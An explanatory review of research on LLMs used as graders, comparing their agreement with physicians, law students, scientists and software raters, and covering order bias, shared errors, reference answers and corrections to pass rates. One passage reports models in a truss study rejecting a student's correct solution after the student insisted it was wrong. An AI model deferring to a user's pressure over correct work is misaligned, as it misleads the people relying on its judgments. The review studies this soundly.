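Raina and colleagues attribute the low chance-corrected figures to most ratings being near the top of the scale. This only partly explains the figure for comprehensiveness. There were few large differences in quality to notice, but the students also hardly agreed about which analyses were better. Their α of 0.09 means that they disagreed 91% as much as they would have by chance. They agreed only on averages, with all three giving the highest average marks to analyses for which an expert had spelled out the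 four steps in the prompt, as did the judges.

One case shows why such ratings vary. A Turkish prison had restricted printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, and the Court accepted that checking large numbers of them would overburden the staff. GPT-5.4 omitted this practical reason. Anyone who reads the Court's judgment can confirm the omission, but how many points to deduct for it is a matter of opinion.

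Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they agree with each other far more than with the students. The noise in the students' ratings weakens this conclusion. If we treat α as a correlation, the three students' mean rating has a reliability of about 0.23 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that mean at only 0.48. A fourth student would correlate with it at 0.14, which is lower than any of the three judges' correlations. These estimates are rough, partly because α also falls when some raters are more generous than others. If the students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.2, a fourth student would reach about 0.29, and only GPT-5.5 would do better. So we can't conclude from these data that the judges are worse than another law student, or tell how they would compare with experienced lawyers.

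A model's prediction of the Court's final ruling can be fully checked, but checking it can't replace grading the model's reasoning. GPT-5.4 predicted 77% to 82% of the rulings correctly, depending on the prompt, but always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. Its reasoning was also hardly better when its prediction was right than when it was wrong (a correlation of 0.08).

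### Medicine

Physicians can agree much more closely than the law students did. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that physicians gave to answers by clinicians and AI models. LLM judges then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The table shows the range for three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. Two scores "agree" if they are within one point on the five-point diagnosis scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other tasks. κ is quadratic weighted kappa, as for the olympiad proofs.

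| What the grader scores | Physicians with each other | Judges with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of possible diagnoses, published hospital cases | 92%, κ = 0.68 | 74–87%, κ = 0.56–0.65 |
| Lists of possible diagnoses, emergency patients | 88%, κ = 0.66 | 86–91%, κ = 0.72–0.77 |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67%, κ = 0.92 | 28–68%, κ = 0.48–0.80 |
| Treatment decisions, a rubric for each question | 95%, κ = 0.90 | 71–84%, κ = 0.86–0.88 |
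| Consultation notes, 10-point rubric | 77%, κ = 0.83 | 75–82%, κ = 0.58–0.81 |

How objective a question sounds is a poor guide to whether experts will give the same grades. Physicians had the lowest κ on the first two tasks, which seem the easiest to check because a list earns full marks if it includes the correct diagnosis. The low κ may be partly because most lists scored well. Physicians reached 0.90 on treatment decisions, which sound more like matters of opinion but came with detailed rubrics.

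Measured by κ, the best of the three judges scored within 0.03 of the physicians on three tasks and above them on emergency diagnoses. It was clearly behind on the 19-point rubric, although Buckley and colleagues say Gemini reached the physician level there because 68% of its scores were close enough, compared with 67% for physicians. The comparison somewhat favors the judges because, where possible, their scores were compared with one the physicians had agreed on or with an average of several scores, while physicians were compared with each other individually.

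The best judge also changed from task to task. Claude agreed with physicians more than the other judges did on emergency diagnoses and consultation notes, but it agreed with them on only 28% of answers scored with the 19-point rubric. Even when the cases were scored on the same five-point scale, Claude gave lower scores than physicians on the published cases (an average of 71%, against 88%) and higher scores on the emergency ones (82%, against 78%).

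Some of the gap seems to come from how strictly physicians apply a rubric rather than from their medical knowledge. Buckley and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on just 93 scored answers to two cases with the 19-point rubric. Its κ on other cases rose from 0.62 to 0.80, matching Gemini's. A model can't learn much medicine from two cases, but it can learn what a particular panel gives points for. The researchers acknowledge that the trained judge also inherits that panel's biases.

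Experts and LLM judges have more room to differ when they are asked only which answer is better. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compare pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their field. The LLM judge was GPT-4, which is now long out of date.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
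|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, when told to act as one | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

All the figures for GPT-4 are multiples of four, so they are probably counts out of 25. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed the result on one question per field, and the gap between experts and lay people is four or five questions.

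GPT-4 often overlooked problems that the experts noticed. A dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist called another harmful because it told someone with a few vague symptoms what condition they probably had. GPT-4 also tended to treat a longer, more detailed answer as clearer, whereas the experts worried about overwhelming a client.

The experts and GPT-4 also compared the answers on particular qualities. On accuracy, the easiest of these to check, they agreed 80% of the time in mental health but only 56% in dietetics. This difference could be due to chance, since there were about ten questions for each quality.

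Other comparisons show the limits of reference answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and gave the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the original answers. Its κ with medical experts was 0.649. An open question can have correct answers that aren't among the original ones, so the judge has to know enough medicine to recognize them. The cases in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) left out information, so there was often no single diagnosis or treatment to look for. The judges had to assess whether an answer showed appropriate uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers.

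Without expert grades, researchers can only compare judges with each other. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two judges that run on local computers agreed with commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. The comparison also showed that one commercial judge reported hallucinations no other judge found. The comparison can't show whether any judge recognizes good dental advice, which DeShong and colleagues leave to a later stage with experts.

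### Scientific laws

Judges also came close to experts on a scientific task with unusually precise questions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave language models scientific data and asked for a formula that explains it. A program can calculate how well a formula predicts new data, so that part needs no judge. LLM judges answered three other questions:

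- Does the formula meet each scientific requirement in a rubric based on published papers? The judge could run code to test the formula as well as read it.
- How much of a hidden law does the formula recover? The judge compared the two on a five-level scale.
- Does a formula that a model wrote from memory match the published one?

On 135 items per question, the judges agreed with the majority of five experts at κ = 0.82 for the requirements, 0.84 for the hidden law and 0.77 for the formulas written from memory.

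Huang and colleagues report that each value lies within the range of κ between pairs of experts. This is good evidence that the judges were usable, but it doesn't establish that they equaled a typical expert, because it is easier to agree with the majority of five experts than with one. If the labels are an even mix of "yes" and "no" and everyone's errors are independent, a judge as accurate as each expert would have a κ of 0.82 with the majority when κ between pairs of experts was only about 0.69.

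People had also done much of the difficult work before the judge started, by checking the requirements against the scientific literature. Prediction scores alone couldn't have replaced that work. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When Huang and colleagues compared two models' formulas for the same problem, the better-fitting formula was also more valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half.

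### Software

In software, LLM judges failed most clearly on a task where people agreed closely. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people on ten tasks. The table gives mean α for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, with three similar tasks in one row.

| What the rater decides | People with each other | Models with people | Models with each other |
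|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two functions have the same goals, operations or effects | 0.71–0.83 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Whether a code change resolved a warning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Whether two summaries of code are similar | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Whether a variable's name fits its value | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Whether a requirement states a cause and effect | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Whether a summary includes everything important | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
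| Whether a summary is accurate | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Whether a summary is concise | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

Except on the task in the second row, the models tended to agree with people more where people agreed more with each other. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.85 across the other nine tasks and 0.45 across all ten.

The exception concerns warnings from tools that scan code for likely mistakes without running it. Raters saw how the code had changed and decided whether the warning was still open, closed, or impossible to trace. This is a factual question, and the two human raters mostly gave the same answer. The models didn't agree with the humans or with each other, so they weren't applying a shared but different standard. These prompts were the longest in the study, so the models may have struggled to find the relevant details. Newer models might do better.

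Ahmed and colleagues suggest using agreement between models to decide whether a task is suitable for models. Low agreement is a useful warning, as the row about code changes shows, but high agreement is less reassuring. On conciseness, the models had an α of 0.74 with each other but only 0.21 with people, who also disagreed among themselves.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 654 pairs of web pages that models had built for the same request. Two experts agreed 65% of the time when they compared pages without a rubric, and 92% of the time with a rubric that broke each request into yes-or-no checks. Most of this improvement came from agreeing more often on when to call a tie. On pairs without ties, agreement rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%.

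The best LLM judge, GPT-4.1, matched the final labels on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for a person. The rubrics helped people much more than they helped LLM judges. Rubrics helped judges when they scored one page at a time, but when they compared two pages side by side, asking which was better worked about as well as giving them a rubric.

To find out why, Li, Zheng and colleagues tested the checks separately, using 502 questions about whether a page could do a particular thing. GPT-4.1, which read the code, answered 75.1% correctly. It recognized 90% of the working features, but 28% of the features it approved didn't work. An AI agent that operated the page also answered 75.1% correctly. It approved fewer broken features but rejected 30% of the working ones, often because it had failed to operate the page properly.

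Judges could also be too literal. One request was for a row of stars to rate "Demonstration", but the page labelled the row "Presentation". People followed their instructions and accepted it as equivalent, but the judges rejected it.

### When narrow questions help

In medical studies, judges generally agree with experts more on narrow questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Among the 13 that reported how often judges agreed with experts, the median was 83%. Judges matched experts on 89% of 13,290 individual statements in summaries of hospital stays, but on 73% of ratings of mental-health counseling. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same answer on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. Agreement was 96–97% on factual accuracy and 91–94% on how well a reply used the patient's context.

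These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they may partly reflect how often the answer was "yes", as with the steps in the legal analyses. Still, a study of Greek bar exam answers, cited by Raina and colleagues, offers some further support, because judges matched experts only when the rubric was tied to specific passages that experts had marked.

Splitting a rating into narrow criteria also shows where a judge fails, which a single overall figure would not. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them.

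But a narrow question can still be hard. The lowest agreement in the healthcare review, 66%, came when GPT-5.2 judged whether a medical term matched a concept exactly, too broadly, too narrowly or not at all. In another study in that review, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. Yet DeepSeek-R1's ratings of one aspect of psychosocial safety, which sounds much less objective, correlated with experts' ratings at 0.94.

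A narrow question leaves little disagreement about what to decide, but the judge still needs a way to find the answer. The judge of scientific formulas could run code and compare a formula with the hidden law. GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a web page worked from its code alone, and GPT-4 had no instructions about which kinds of advice might harm a client.

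## Why do judges err where people agree, and what reduces the errors?

LLM judges don't necessarily do better on less subjective tasks, because the things that divide people are only part of what makes a task hard for a model. When political science coders disagreed about an ambiguous text, the models tended to disagree about it too. But models also did badly at tracing code warnings and judging formal logic, where people mostly or always agreed. The level of human disagreement is a poor guide to whether a model can answer correctly, or whether something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers, affects its choice.

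### Judging a question the model can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the assumption directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, each meant to have one unambiguous answer, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure.

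Five of the models had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts (κ), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, own answer as reference | Couldn't answer, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
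| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Human markers had reached a verdict on every answer in these pairs, yet the judges' agreement with them fell sharply on questions the judges couldn't answer. The judges erred because they didn't have the correct answer. The markers may also have agreed less about those questions, even after the exclusions, but noisy human verdicts would also have lowered the figures in the last column, where GPT-4o reached 0.83.

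*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link between solving and judging in a much larger comparison, which tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Models that solved more problems generally judged solutions more accurately. But the better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a related model had written.

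Some of the evidence for this link is weaker than it looks. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 could find the first wrong step in a worked solution, or recognize that there was none. Both models were right 34 to 46 percentage points more often on problems they had solved than on problems they hadn't. But they recognized 73–97% of the fully correct solutions and located the error in only 5–10% of the flawed ones, so nearly all their successes involved correct solutions. Those solutions probably belong to easier problems, which the models are also more likely to solve, and this alone could produce the link.

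The 5–10% may not be real either, because the benchmark starts numbering steps at zero. In one example, GPT-4 described the same error as the human annotator but placed it in step 3 instead of step 2, which counted as a failure.

A judge can also misjudge answers to a problem it can solve. *S2J (2025)* calls this the solve-to-judge gap. In an early example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved an elementary mathematics problem when asked separately, but misjudged two answers to the same problem because the answers misled it. GPT-4 sometimes repeated a mistake from the answers even when the prompt told it to work out its own solution first.

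### When checking is easier than solving

The usual reply is that a judge may be able to check a solution without solving the problem. For example, anyone who can spot a repeated digit can check a finished Sudoku, even if filling in the grid would take them an hour.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars used in roofs and bridges. Each model solved between 64.5% and 97% of them. When shown a student's solution with one planted error, every model identified the first wrong step at least 90.4% of the time.

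The two tasks weren't quite equivalent, because the models saw force diagrams when checking that they hadn't had when solving. The researchers planted only two kinds of error, both involving wrong signs, and left out problems where neither applied. A real student's misunderstanding might be harder to find than these planted errors.

*Hard2Verify (2025)* makes a similar comparison for very difficult mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then checked each step of their own work. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. But if 60% of a model's steps are correct, a judge that approves every step also judges 60% of them correctly. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

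Lu and colleagues use a more practical measure. Suppose a model keeps producing solutions until a judge accepts one. Their "verifier gain" is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose 60 of every 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 54 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 27 points. If the judge instead accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 9 points.

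Mathematical and logical tasks had the largest gains in their experiments. One likely reason is that a judge can test a proposed solution against the conditions of such a problem, but usually has to know a fact already to check it. Tasks on which people agree equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much easier they are to check than to solve.

### Order, length and familiar text

Judges also respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is correct, such as the order in which answers appear. A slight preference for the first answer does little harm when both are about equally good, but it can turn a correct verdict into an error when one of them is wrong.

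The order of the answers can still change the verdict, even with strong models as judges. Feng and colleagues asked judges to compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. (A tie in one order and a win in the other counts as inconsistent.) GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers.

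Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, two judges in commercial use had test–retest reliability above 0.95 despite position bias above 0.10.

Judges seem to favor longer answers much less than they used to. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each list with reworded copies of its items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* reported a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges, but it used only one prompt for comparing answers, so other prompts might give a different result.

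It is harder to say whether judges favor familiar text. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. Judges may prefer their own style, or they may lack the knowledge to recognize their mistakes, since a model often gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. An expert's reference answer reduced the difference, which suggests that missing knowledge explains at least part of it.

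What a user says about an answer can also affect the verdict. In another part of the truss study, a simulated student submitted a flawless solution and insisted that it was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. Not all of this is blind deference, because the student also claimed that friends, the professor and the textbook had a different result, which would be decent evidence if true. The researchers also didn't test how the models judged correct work when asked neutrally, so some may doubt correct solutions too often even without pressure from the student.

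Judges may also misapply the criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues review research that found that models often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. Such a judge can give consistent scores that don't measure the intended quality.

### Errors that judges share

Taking a vote among several judges may cancel out such errors, but how well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

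If three judges are each right on 80% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 89.6%, as it would be with human raters. If 15% of the items instead mislead all three judges, and they err independently on the rest, each judge can still be right on 80% overall, but the majority is right on only 84%. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 85%. Any two judges now agree on 91% of items, compared with 68% before, even though the majority vote is less accurate.

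Real judges share errors, as the five in the Indian-language study appeared to. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that much of the agreement between leading models comes from surface features they all respond to, such as formatting.

Panels can still help. Feng and colleagues report improvements of up to 15%, but they measured how consistent the verdicts were, not how often they were right. The members also need to be good judges individually. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that panels of cheap models matched developers' judgments of poor texts less well than panels of leading models did.

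Choosing judges from different model families is a sensible precaution. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, checking a solution with a model from another family brought larger gains than checking it with a related model or with the model that wrote it. The gains were smaller when the two models' answers were more alike.

### Reference answers

The most direct way to help a judge that can't solve a problem is to give it the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it two models' answers in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments (70%). The number of errors fell to 6 (30%) when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 (15%) when it received a reference answer.

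The reference in this test was GPT-4's own answer, written before it saw the two answers it was judging. GPT-4 received no outside knowledge, so the improvement came from separating the solving from the judging. With only 20 judgments on ten questions, the true failure rate with a reference could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

A reference written by the judge itself can also mislead it if the answer is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions they took from MT-Bench. In their own experiments, using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference raised its κ from 0.78 to 0.86 when that answer was correct, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 when it wasn't.

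They also compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer, using all five judges.

| Reference given to the judge | κ with people |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by a person | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Correct answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| Expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Judges did far worse with a subtly wrong reference than with none, while an irrelevant one made little difference. Someone therefore has to check the references, but may not have to write them. With an expert's reference, even a weak judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged pairs at least as well as GPT-4o did without one.

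Judges can become very accurate when a question has only one final answer and the reference contains it. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving (2026)* had GPT-5 mark solutions with access to the textbook answers. A check of 600 marks found 14 mistakes, or 2.3%. Judges were much less reliable on olympiad proofs, even when given a correct solution.

Judges don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones that contradicted what the judge had learned in training, and told the judge to mark answers against the new reference. Half of the answers being marked matched the new reference and half matched the original. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, accuracy changed as follows.

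| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that relied entirely on its own beliefs would score 0% with the replaced references, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%. The judges most often erred by rejecting an answer that matched the reference, so GPT-4o and the standard Qwen model were probably close to rejecting everything. The drop in scores was smaller when the replacement was a plausible answer, and almost disappeared when the replacement was what the judge already believed. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem.

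Judges are sometimes right to ignore a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges mark a correct answer as correct even though the reference was wrong. But a judge that does this may also reject a correct reference, for example because the facts have changed since the judge was trained. GPT-5's result suggests that recent models mostly follow the reference, which makes it more important to check that the reference is correct.

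### Code, rubrics and reasoning

A judge may be unnecessary when a program can check the answer. In the truss study, two independent methods of calculation had to agree on each problem's solution, and a program then compared the models' final answers with it. No program graded the models' explanations to students, however.

If no program can check the answers, a judge can at least use the same criteria every time. Feng and colleagues suggest that judges are often inconsistent because they weigh different qualities in different comparisons. A judge might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its detail, which produces no ranking. When judges first wrote a rubric for the question, inconsistency between the two orders of presenting the answers fell by 16.1%, and contradictions across a whole set of answers fell by 11.0%. But a rubric written by the judge can't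 supply knowledge the judge lacks, and it may lead the judge to apply the wrong standard more consistently.

More reasoning helps with some errors and does little for others. It helped Qwen-3-30B follow references, and having GPT-4 solve problems before judging answers reduced its failures in the MT-Bench test. But in Feng and colleagues' experiments, increasing a model's reasoning depth only slightly improved its consistency.

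Reasoning may also add little when a model checks its own work. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that a second check adds little if the model already checked its solution while writing it. This fits their finding that training models to reason made them better at checking other families' solutions but not at improving their own.

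Training a model specifically to judge can also reduce errors. The model in *Calibrated Reasoning (2025)* at first gave high scores to nearly everything. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, taught it to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, even when both answers in a pair were wrong. This matters because a judge that only learns to pick the better of two answers never has to mark both as wrong.

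Simpler precautions reduce the effect of order. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. Assigning the order at random takes less compute and keeps the order from favoring either system on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

Even if a judge's errors remain, researchers who know how common they are can correct the total. Suppose a share *p* of answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share it passes is then

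m = ps + (1 − p)f

and solving for *p* gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, then *f*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 0.20. If that judge accepts 70% of all answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 67%.

In this example the correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Real judges' errors can be less balanced. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use (2025)* had judges mark mathematics answers against a supplied correct answer, and checked 100 of each judge's verdicts. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%. All the mistakes involved units. If the false positive rate is a share of the wrong answers and the false negative rate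 a share of the correct ones, a 70% pass rate from Gemma means that about 65% of answers are correct, and the same pass rate from GPT-4o means about 78%.

The corrected figure is only as precise as the estimates of the error rates. If researchers estimate *s* and *f* in the first example from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the estimated true rate of 67% has a margin of error of about five points, even if the judge grades a million more answers. The formula also becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. If it accepts 75% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, a one-point change in its pass rate moves the corrected rate by almost seven points.

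The judge's error rates also have to be measured on answers like those being graded. The study of coding agents showed that applying rates from an old version of an agent to a new one can make the comparison much worse. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* builds the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate of a system's performance. It can also let these rates differ between groups of outputs, which helps when a judge is good at grading some kinds of answer and bad at others. However, no such method corrects individual verdicts.

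All of this requires a true label for each item in the sample, and a purely subjective task has none. Researchers could treat the majority's opinion as the correct label, but the result would describe that group's taste.

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a check for cases where no reliable labels exist. It tests whether a language model can reconstruct a passage from the labels being checked without changing the meaning. Passing suggests that the labels contain information about the text, but it doesn't provide the error rates that the formula needs.
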